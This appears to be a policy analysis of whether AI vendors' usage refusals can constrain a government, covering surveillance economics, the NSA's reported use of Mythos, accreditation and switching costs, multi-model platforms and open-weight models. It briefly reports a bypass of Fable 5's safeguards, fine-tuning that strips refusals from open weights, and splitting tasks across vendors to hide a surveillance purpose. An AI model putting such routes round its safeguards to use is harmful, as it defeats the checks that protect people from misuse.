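How accurate a surveillance system must be depends on what the government wants it for. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system scans 300 million people for 3,000 who are planning violence, catches 90 percent of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would produce 2,700 correct flags and about 300,000 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged people would be a plotter. If a better model cut the false flags to a tenth, the share would rise to about one in twelve. An agency that wants to catch plotters and leave everyone else alone therefore has good reason to want the best model available, but a worse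 one can be enough to frighten critics, because people are still afraid of being flagged when many of the flags are wrong.

Price wouldn't protect anyone either. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At those rates, reading 100,000 tokens of records about each of 300 million people would cost roughly $26 million, $14 million and $360,000 respectively. The real bill could be several times larger, because a model carrying out an attack probably rereads much of the same text at a discount that wouldn't apply to new records, but a rich state could still afford any of the three.

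It is harder to say whether autonomous weapons need a frontier model. Software other than language models steers the aircraft and keeps the camera on a vehicle, and the firms that sell that software can ignore Anthropic's terms. A model like Claude might add judgment about whom to attack.

If Amodei is right that current models are too unreliable for that, a refusal will begin to constrain the government only when a model first becomes reliable enough. If that model's maker refused, the government would have to wait for a rival to catch up. Recent gaps between rival models suggest a wait of weeks or months, or longer if the nearest rival also refused. A government willing to accept more mistakes could start sooner with a worse model, and no vendor could stop it by withholding a better one.

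### Is refusal weakest where people most fear abuse?

Surveillance of a whole population mostly doesn't need a frontier model. Most of the tasks involved require a fixed level of capability that several vendors can provide, and the governments people have most reason to fear are also the least concerned about errors. A vendor's refusal can delay such a system while a capability is new, but it has little effect once open-weight models have the same capability.

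The claim fits other abuses less well. To break into a journalist's phone, for example, the government has to beat the phone maker's security engineers, who also use AI. A vendor with a real lead in building exploits could make that harder for a while by refusing to help, though the Firefox result shows how much a weaker model can do before a fix reaches users.

People mostly worry that surveillance will work, but many worry that autonomous weapons will malfunction. Refusing to supply the most reliable model for weapons can increase that risk if the government goes ahead with a less reliable one. A vendor in Anthropic's position has to judge whether officials would wait for a better model.

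### The NSA and Mythos

Within seven weeks of Trump's ban, Anthropic had a model that parts of the government wanted anyway. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in testing it found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level security puzzles. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for wide release and gave it to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* notes that some people doubted this reasoning.

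On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos across the federal government. On 17 April, Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was already using Mythos Preview. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which was arguing in court that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

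Axios also claimed that use was spreading within the department, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), which adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The known use at that stage was defensive. The agency was scanning its own systems for weaknesses, according to eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*.

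Access elsewhere in the government was uneven. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, did not have Mythos Preview. CISA received full access only around 10 June, and *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the White House had still not set clear rules for using the model. The published accounts don't attribute the delay to a refusal by Anthropic, which had briefed the agency on what the model could do.

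The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, partly because of the security risk. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials, including the AI adviser David Sacks, also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The Next Web interprets the opposition as the government trying to keep the model for itself.

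By June, the reported work included cyberattacks. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026), published by TechSpot on 5 June, summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model to particular jobs. Someone close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations or whether the NSA had used Mythos in any. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report.

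The government then cut off part of its own supply. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* traces the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

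Some NSA analysts learned on a Friday later that month that they would lose access to Mythos 5. The agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to test them, reportedly lost access too. One of the anonymous sources for Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* thought the agency might keep earlier versions under older arrangements.

Senator Mark Warner had said that month that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. An editor at The Economist later wrote that, according to an American official, Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director, and that the work was part of a controlled red-team exercise. The story is still evidence that the NSA found the model valuable, but not that Mythos had broken into nearly all of those systems.

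Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* dates the end of the controls to 30 June, 18 days after they began. No vendor refused anything in this episode. Officials took a leading model away from their own analysts to serve another security aim, which suggests they thought a short interruption was tolerable. The episode doesn't show how they would have reacted if Anthropic had imposed the same interruption to win an argument.

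### How long a technical lead gives leverage

AISI's simulated network attacks offer a rough measure of Mythos Preview's lead. One, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and by May AISI had reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled.

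By this measure, OpenAI caught up with Anthropic within weeks, and OpenAI had already agreed terms with the Pentagon. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos in April until the Pentagon accepted its two limits, officials could have waited for GPT-5.5.

Finishing a test, however, doesn't show how reliably each model succeeds, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The NSA was still using Mythos in June, more than a month after GPT-5.5 came out. Either Mythos remained better at something the agency cared about, or the agency saw no reason to move work that was going well.

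A few weeks can also matter more in cyber work than in most other fields, because whoever finds a flaw first can repair it or exploit it. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos by early June. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a jump in published vulnerabilities after the model appeared. An agency without access in those weeks would have left its own systems exposed for longer and permanently lost some ways into other people's systems as their owners fixed the flaws. A refusal timed for such a moment could hurt a government even though a rival's model was only a month away.

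A vendor has to keep being first to keep that kind of leverage. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June, but by August OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched it at finding known flaws, scoring 83.6 percent to Mythos 5's 83.8 percent in Z.ai's comparison. Anthropic's lead may have lasted longer on other cyber tasks.

Anthropic does not seem to have used its lead to bargain over surveillance or weapons. It supplied the NSA and sent engineers to help, while the rest of the department continued replacing Claude. Published reports don't include the terms of that arrangement, so the NSA may have accepted limits that Hegseth had rejected. Anthropic's visible gain from Mythos was an exception to the ban for work it was already willing to do. The department kept its demand for "any lawful use" in other vendors' contracts, and in November Michael still called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

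## What does it cost a government to change models?

Rival models have lately caught up with the leading model within weeks or months, but a government can't immediately use a new model on classified data. Engineers have to install it on a classified network, officials have to approve it, and staff have to connect it to their other software and learn how it fails. This work accounts for most of the switching cost, S, and the delay, d, in the earlier calculation.

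### From contract to secret network

A government that switches to a new model usually needs a contract with its maker. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed managers at AI firms and found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. He recommends "other transaction" agreements, which leave more room for negotiation than an ordinary federal contract. A government can also get a model as part of an integrator's product, as the Pentagon seems to have done with Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was cleared for classified work in late 2024 and hosted by Palantir. Anthropic announced its own $200 million defence contract in July 2025, according to Military Times' *Hegseth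 wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

Secret networks have no open link to the internet, so the company can't answer requests from its own data centres. Someone has to install a copy of the model in a cloud that the Pentagon has approved for secret data. The department grades clouds by impact level (IL), and Okta's *How an IL4 Identity Provider Successfully Services IL5 Environments* (2023) gives examples of these levels.

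| Impact level | Data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public | A public website |
| IL4 | Unclassified but controlled | Email, recruiting |
| IL5 | National security systems | Logistics in a war zone |
| IL6 | Classified, up to Secret | Command and control |

The Department of Defense (DOD, 2025) requires its programme managers to choose cloud services that hold a provisional authorisation, though missions above Secret follow separate rules. *Current Cloud Service Providers* (DoD Cyber Exchange, 2025) lists Amazon's Secret Region, for example, as authorised at Impact Level 6 (IL6).

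To get that authorisation, a cloud company has outside assessors test its service's security and report any weaknesses, and it plans how to fix them. For IL6, assessors start with the strictest civilian set of security controls and add the Defense Department's own, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

Even when a model runs on an approved cloud, an official has to sign an authority to operate (ATO) for each system that will use it, accepting whatever risk remains. GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this process can take as long as two years, by which time a model would be out of date. The cloud's authorisation saves some of that time because, as AWS points out, programme managers can reuse it instead of examining the cloud again themselves.

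Engineers then connect the model to data and set permissions so that it shows analysts only the files they are allowed to see. A shared data platform makes this easier because a new model can use the existing connections. Stanley said the department's War Data Platform took in dozens of new feeds in real time during one recent operation.

The department has to test the new model on its own material before relying on it, because a good public benchmark score doesn't show how well the model reads military reports. Staff need training too. In July 2026, a Pentagon team went to Pearl Harbor to teach sailors to build AI agents.

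### FedRAMP and its faster route

The civilian controls come from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the GSA runs so that agencies can share one security approval for each cloud service. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 300 approved services in April 2023. The 24 largest agencies were using them under 1,478 authorisations, about five per service.

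GAO also asked what approval had cost between 2020 and 2022. Agencies mostly estimated between $69,000 and $400,000 for each service they sponsored. Eight vendors estimated between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, for a total of $12.4 million. These figures are rough because the vendors counted different things. One vendor's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business included staff and new infrastructure in its $3 million.

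Defence controls cost extra, but even $3.7 million is less than 2 percent of a $200 million contract. For a leading AI company, the main burden of approval is the time it takes.

FedRAMP (2025) says that final authorisation had been taking more than a year, and that a new vendor with an agency sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. GSA (2025) announced that it had cut authorisation time to about five weeks. That figure probably leaves out most of the work, since FedRAMP describes a similar improvement, to under 30 days, as a reduction in "final review time". A vendor still has to build a compliant service and have it assessed before the final review starts.

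FedRAMP's new route, 20x, is meant to shorten that earlier work by replacing much of the paperwork with evidence that software can check automatically. FedRAMP gives AI services priority on this route, according to FedTech (2026). Approvals come in four classes, and FedRAMP (2026) gives the timetable:

- Class A, the entry level, opened on 3 August 2026. A vendor can apply with an ordinary commercial security audit and before it has any federal customer.
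- Classes B and C, for systems where a breach would do limited or serious harm, opened on 31 August. FedRAMP had hoped to open them by the end of March.
- Class D, for systems where a breach could be catastrophic, was due for a pilot in late 2026 and general use in early 2027.

The fast route was not yet available for secret networks while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, because IL6, the security level for those networks, builds on the equivalent of Class D. The route could help a civilian agency change vendors sooner.

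### What a swap breaks

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The harder part is changing everything people have built around the old model.

Developers adjust prompts, the written instructions for a model, by trial and error until one model responds well. Another model may respond differently to the same prompt. Tool connections let a model search a database or run a program, and a replacement may pick the wrong tool or fill in a request incorrectly. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on the customer's own examples, changes the weights of only one model. The government can keep the examples, but it has to pay for the training again.

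Agents are especially sensitive to a change of model because they need many steps in a row to go right. If the old model gets each of ten steps right 99 percent of the time, the agent completes the whole job about 90 percent of the time. If a new model gets each step right 97 percent of the time, the agent completes the job only about 74 percent of the time. Users who compared the two models on single questions might hardly notice a difference.

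Maven had many such dependencies. According to a Reuters report carried by Military Times in March, the system used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff had already gone back to Microsoft Excel for work they used to give Claude.

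Users also have to learn what mistakes the new model tends to make. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too much. She told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. Analysts who have learned to watch for Claude's typical mistakes may miss the different ones its replacement makes.

Some of this work happens once per vendor and some with every new model. The division below is a judgment based on what each job involves.

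| Work | First model from a new vendor | Next model from the same vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and vetting | All of it | Little |
| Approval of the hosting service | All of it, unless an approved cloud hosts the model | A notice or partial review |
| ATO for each system | New or amended | Perhaps amended |
| Prompts, tools and agents | Rewrite and test | Test and repair |
| Fine-tuning | Repeat | Repeat |
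| Evaluation | Run the tests again | Run the tests again |
| Users' habits | Relearn | Relearn in part |

The right-hand column matters because the Pentagon wants every vendor's latest model within 30 days of release. It would have had to test its prompts and agents against each new Claude even without a dispute with Anthropic. Only the extra work of moving to a rival counts as a cost of switching, so a government that upgrades often can leave a vendor more easily. In the earlier invented example, S was 60. If the department would have done 20 of that work anyway for its next upgrade, the refused use has to be worth only 80/17, or about 4.7 a month, to justify a switch, down from 5.9.

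### Why removal took so long

When the department said in October that it had stopped using Claude, Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed "these things are not just plug and play". She added that removing them can be painful once they are integrated, according to the report as republished by MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. In March she had said that even routine software changes are slow at the Pentagon, where installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

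Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that recertification could take months, which was closer to the 220 days the department took. Saunders may still have been right about some systems, because an office can stop using Claude without having a certified replacement, and the return to Excel suggests that some did.

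Reluctance caused part of the delay. One Pentagon technologist said that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

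So 220 days may overstate how long the engineering had to take, because staff who believed from the start that the ban was permanent might have finished sooner. But it also leaves out the time people needed, after Claude was gone, to work as well as they had before.

### Rules a government can waive

Hegseth treated much of the approval process as an obstacle he could remove. His January strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. It also called for rapid "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts an ATO that another part has granted. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers" about rules that slow data sharing, testing and approval.

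Other reforms were already under way or soon followed. In April 2025 the department launched a Software Fast Track to change how it tests and authorises software, according to DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025). GovCIO's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is now overhauling the ATO process. Stanley's office is trying out AI agents that write the compliance documents.

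The most promising reform for making it easier to switch models may be the continuous authorization to operate (ATO), under which officials approve a team's process for building and monitoring software instead of reviewing every new version from scratch. But Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) found only four Army platforms with this kind of approval.

The department took only about two months to reach agreements for the classified networks, but it moved more slowly where there was less urgency. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform, on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That was 185 days after the ban, even though both makers were willing and the data was less sensitive.

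A board can waive testing, but people still have to rewrite prompts and repair agents, and the errors that tests would have caught then turn up in live work, perhaps in a list of targets. Someone also has to install the model on hardware inside the secret network and connect it to the data. More engineers and better-designed software can speed up this work, and Trump's June memorandum tries to make some of it reusable. It gave agencies 120 days to draft standard methods for testing AI and to start joint exchanges of data and models. The White House also told them to update their procurement so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors.

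A determined government can mostly choose how much the paperwork slows it down, but the integration work takes a minimum time that depends on how deeply the old model is built into its systems. Switching models in Maven took months, while an office that uses a model only to answer questions could switch in days once a rival has approval.

Central approval is less of an obstacle to changing models in Britain. In 2023 its Ministry of Defence began replacing accreditation with Secure by Design, which makes a project's own leaders responsible for managing its cyber risks throughout its life. In principle, they can accept the risk of a new model without waiting for a separate accreditor. They would still have to fix their prompts and agents to work with the new model, as the Americans would, probably with fewer engineers.

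A government may also have less control over systems it shares with an ally. MyJoyOnline's BBC report says that some American allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington. If the Pentagon changes the model in Maven, those allies may have to adapt to a switch they didn't choose.

### Why accreditation favours the vendor already inside

Accreditation gives a refusing vendor leverage if it already has approval and its rivals don't. In the invented example, total costs are 100 and the horizon is 24 months. If an approved rival could take over in three months, the government would get 21 months of use, and the refused use would have to be worth about 4.8 a month to cover those costs. If an unapproved rival with an equally good model needed Saunders's 18 months, the government would get only six months of use, and the threshold would rise to about 16.7 a month.

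Anthropic had this advantage until the department opened its classified networks to rivals.

The same rules weaken a refusal by a company whose model hasn't been approved. If it announces that it won't allow surveillance, officials lose nothing they are using and avoid the work of approving its model. The company could still have some influence if its model were far better than the approved ones, but the government would have to spend months on accreditation before it benefited. A company that wants its limits to matter therefore has a reason to get approved before insisting on them. Once it depends on the revenue, though, it also has more to lose by refusing.

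The model maker doesn't fully control this protection, either. When a model runs in another company's approved cloud, that company holds the approval and can host a rival's model under it. The government can also take an approval away, as it did with Anthropic.

FedRAMP's reforms make it easier for new vendors to enter without removing existing ones. Approvals under the previous system stay active until at least the end of 2028, according to FedRAMP, and new vendors can already use the new 20x process for less sensitive work. As more vendors qualify, a refusal by any one of them will constrain the government less.

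## Do multi-model platforms make AI models interchangeable?

A government that expects to change models again can put a layer of software between its applications and whichever model they use. An official told Vincent in August 2026 that the Department of War was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". If such a platform worked perfectly, the government could replace a vendor that refused by changing a setting.

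### The layer between application and model

An application usually connects to a model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program sends requests to another. Companies' APIs differ, so a program written for one company's model may not work with another's. A multi-model platform gives developers a common interface and translates each request into the format the chosen model requires.

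A router sends each request to a model. It can follow a fixed rule, such as sending all translation to one model, or pick the cheapest model that usually handles that kind of task well. It can also pass a request to a second model if the first is unavailable or declines. A vendor on such a platform can train its model to decline a job, but that stops the job only if the other models decline it too.

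Besides shared connections to data, the platform needs a test suite of past tasks with answers that people have approved. Before anyone relies on a new model, engineers run it through these tasks to find out how much the swap would reduce quality.

A platform helps most when a government wants to move only the refused use. In the earlier invented example, a use had to be worth about 0.9 a month to justify adding a second vendor for it. If that vendor's model is already on the platform, the cost might fall from 15 to 3 and the wait from seven months to one. The use would then have to be worth only 3/23, or about 0.13 a month, so a government would switch even for a use it valued little.

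### Moving a report-drafting tool

Suppose an office has a tool that drafts a daily summary of patrol reports. An officer picks a date and a region on a form, and the tool sends a prompt to model A. The model searches a database and returns a draft with a reference number after each claim. A small program turns the numbers into links so an editor can check the sources.

The office now changes the setting from model A to model B. The form, the database and the permissions work as before. Engineers then run model B on 200 past days for which the office has approved summaries. These results are invented:

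| Why the draft failed | Model A | Model B, old prompt | Model B, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| References in the wrong place | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| Search missed some reports | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Draft left out an incident | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Draft misspelled a unit's name | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failures out of 200 | 12 | 50 | 14 |

Model B tends to put its references at the end of the draft, where the linking program can't use them. It also writes some dates in a format the database can't read. Engineers fix most of these problems by rewriting the prompt and adjusting the search instructions, and the total falls almost to model A's level.

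But editors can't spot a missing incident just by reading the draft, as they could a misspelled name. They have to start comparing drafts with the original reports, which takes up some of the time the tool was saving. The test suite still works unchanged and is probably the most valuable part, because an office without one would have discovered these faults in live summaries.

### Who chooses the models?

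| Platform | Models in late 2026 | Who sets the list | Who chooses from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil, Grok | Department of War | Each user |
| Maven Smart System | ChatGPT and Grok, probably others | Palantir and the department | People building applications |
| Clouds' government regions | Varies by cloud and security level | The cloud company, with government approval | The customer agency |
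| USAi | Several companies' models (four companies at launch) | GSA | Each agency |

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. By the end of August it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Fortune (2026). The department had planned to add Claude but dropped the plan because of the dispute with Anthropic.

Adding the other two models took longer than planned. Pentagon leaders had promised Grok for "early 2026", according to JTNC, the military's tactical networking centre. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both arrived on 31 August, in ChatGPT's case after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The department can switch quickly between models already on a platform, but it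 has to add them first.

The anonymous official who worked much faster with Claude at home also told Vincent, "There's no API access to GenAI.mil." Without an API, staff can't connect their own software to the platform, so they have no applications to move from one model to another. Users, rather than a router, have to choose which model gets each question. They can also put the same question to all three models and get what the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls "a first, second and third opinion".

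The products on GenAI.mil can also create dependence on their vendors. ChatGPT Mil offers custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms. If OpenAI left, staff would have to rebuild them with Gemini or Grok.

Specialists can combine the platform with other systems. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a Pentagon task force that builds agents with GenAI.mil, Maven and the War Data Platform. The task force's leader said in November that one agent had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15.

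Maven comes closer to a common interface. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven reaches language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Palantir's commercial customers choose from AIP's catalogue of models, but few models are available on classified networks. Palantir calls its software model-agnostic, but when Emil Michael discussed adding Claude's rivals to those networks, he said "it wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models that easily".

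Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on 11 October that the department had replaced Claude with no operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron, and said people building applications choose among them. He was describing the whole department, so Maven may not offer models from all four companies. Sankar also has a commercial reason to make the change sound easy, since he credits the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's growth.

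The large cloud companies sell access to AI models in government regions, which are groups of data centres set aside for government customers. An agency there can choose only from the models its cloud company has installed at the right security level. Wei and Shu note that Amazon promoted Anthropic's models for secure government use in late 2024, including in plans for its Top Secret region. A cloud company could also refuse a government itself, whatever the model makers decide.

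GSA launched USAi for civilian agencies in August 2025 as a six-month trial. xAI was not among the four companies that supplied models at launch, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. USAi has most of the parts an interchangeable system needs. It advertises a "unified API framework" for several companies' models, and FedTech (2025) reports that agencies can decide who uses which model, compare models on standard tests and write their own tests. The platform also adds its own instructions and safety limits, according to U.S. Digital Corps, a GSA technology fellowship. An agency that switches models on USAi may therefore still face a restriction set by the government itself.

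USAi's free trial has ended, and GSA has not yet announced prices for the paid service that will follow. An agency that built applications on USAi would depend on GSA to keep it running with a good range of models.

Digital marketplaces speed up an earlier step, choosing a vendor. Companies offer their products to the Pentagon through short videos on Tradewinds, one such marketplace. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) quotes Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that such methods have cut vendor selection "from months to single-digit days".

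### A design for replaceable models

Wei and Shu ask military buyers whether a mission could continue without a particular supplier. Their design is meant to ensure that it could. The government would own the software that controls how models are used, and could replace one commercial model with another.

In this design, data enters with a label showing its source and reliability. One or more models analyse it and return structured findings, never commands. Government software routes the work, checks how confident the model is and chooses a fallback if necessary. Another layer applies the government's own rules and sends doubtful cases to reviewers. A designated person must approve any action with serious consequences. A log records the model, its version, the prompt and what people did with the answer, so officials can trace a mistake or return to an older version.

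To keep models replaceable, the system converts every model's output to a common format before other software uses it. The government keeps its red lines and escalation rules in its own layer, outside any vendor's prompts and filters.

The design remains untested, and Wei and Shu keep the internal methods of its underlying framework, the "Energetic Paradigm", as trade secrets. Other engineers could build something similar from the description, but they couldn't check how well the original works. The paper says researchers still need to develop ways to measure how well a system survives a substitution and whether its records stay complete when vendors change.

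Many of the parts are familiar, and platforms such as USAi and AIP already use some of them. It is less clear whether a military system stays dependable when its model changes. A common format, for example, makes two models' answers look alike but does not make them equally trustworthy. Suppose the software sends a finding to a reviewer only when the model reports less than 90 percent confidence. Among findings with 90 percent confidence or more, model A is right 95 percent of the time and model B 80 percent. After a switch to model B, the rule still runs without an error message, but one in five of the findings that skip review is wrong, up from one in twenty.

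Maven kept working while engineers replaced Claude, but Claude was still available at the time, so the replacement didn't show whether Maven would keep working if a vendor suddenly withdrew its model. The department could test this by disconnecting one vendor's model during an exercise and counting the tasks people could still finish.

### What the vendor can't see

A vendor that sells directly to an agency knows who its customer is and may see the requests. An integrator puts its own software between the agency and the model, and the text that software sends may not mention the user or the purpose. A request to summarise records by person looks much the same whether the user is auditing a payroll or watching protesters.

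CSIS cites news reports that the Pentagon used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic depended on the Pentagon or Palantir to tell it about such uses, though the reports don't show that Palantir hid the operation from it.

A platform that routes requests to different vendors' models can hide the overall purpose from each vendor, even if the vendors read every request they receive. For example, one company's model might translate intercepted calls, a second might match the names to other databases, and a third might write a profile of each person. Each vendor would see ordinary clerical work, and only the people running the platform could see that the tasks together amount to mass surveillance.

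An integrator could also make a usage restriction easier to enforce, because it can log who asked for what across every model. A vendor could require the integrator to block certain workflows, or to let an independent auditor with security clearance read the logs. But the government would have to agree, and a department that insists on "any lawful use" probably wouldn't.

### If the integrator refuses

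The platform that connects AI models can become harder to leave as the models become easier to exchange. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command of the US military uses Maven. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, based on a report of 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In 2024, the Middle East command's version alone drew on 179 data sources.

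The Pentagon has also been getting rid of its alternatives to Maven. Stanley said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and was spreading to logistics and budgeting. In exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. If the corps lost Maven, it would have trouble finding enough people to do the same work.

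NATO's purchase gives a rough idea of how long a new platform takes. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) reports that the alliance bought Maven for its top military command in March 2025 after a six-month procurement, and declared it fully technically capable on 22 June 2026, about 21 months after procurement began. In the earlier invented example, where switching costs 100 in total and officials plan over 24 months, a 21-month wait leaves three months of use. The refused use would have to be worth about 33 a month to justify replacing the integrator, compared with 5.9 a month to justify replacing the model. An integrator's platform would probably also cost more to replace, which would raise the figure.

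An integrator's refusal could therefore constrain a government more than a model vendor's, but only if the government needs the integrator's continuing cooperation. Palantir says Maven's users don't need it. Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British and European business, told Reuters in October that there were "no kill switches" and that customers could operate the software without Palantir. If he is right, Palantir could stop selling to NATO and the existing system would keep running, though it would gradually get worse without updates, repairs and connections to new data sources. A ban on particular uses would rest on a contract, as Anthropic's did.

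Mosley was trying to reassure European governments after trouble with a satellite operator. Gray (2026), in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*, reports that Ukraine had found new limits on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. A satellite operator provides its service continuously and can restrict it immediately. An integrator that runs its software as a remote service would have similar power, but one that installs the software on the customer's own machines gives up most of it.

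An integrator may also be less willing to refuse. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, so the company would have a lot to lose. Google did leave Project Maven, the programme that produced the system, after employees protested in 2018. Palantir took over soon afterwards and the work continued, but the programme was then only about a year old and far fewer people depended on it than do today.

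Germany and France have so far avoided this dependence by declining to adopt Maven for their own forces, and France has developed its own service, Arcadia. A refusal by Palantir would affect them mainly through NATO.

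## Can governments rely on open-weight models or build their own?

A multi-model platform still needs companies that are willing to supply it. A government can do without them if it runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, on its own computers. It can also build a model or pay a national company to build one. Most states can afford to run an existing open-weight model, but few could attempt to train one that keeps pace with the best commercial models, which costs billions of dollars.

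### Why a developer can't take its weights back

In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so they fit on an external hard drive. Once a government has copied them, its copy will keep working even if Moonshot removes the download, changes the terms of its next model or goes out of business.

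Anyone who has a model's published weights can also train it further to remove its refusals. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, OpenAI made versions of its own gpt-oss models that would not refuse requests in sensitive fields, as an attacker might, and still released the gpt-oss models in August 2025.

That leaves the licence, the legal terms that come with the download. DeepSeek's licence for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as copies carry the copyright and permission notice. By contrast, DeepSeek (2023), a licence that the company later applied to its V3 model, restricts use. The copy at ConductAtlas lists prohibited uses, including "For military use in any way". Anyone who supplies the model to others must hold them to the same limits, and DeepSeek says that adapted versions must carry them too. On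 paper, if an integrator fine-tuned V3 for an army, both would breach the licence.

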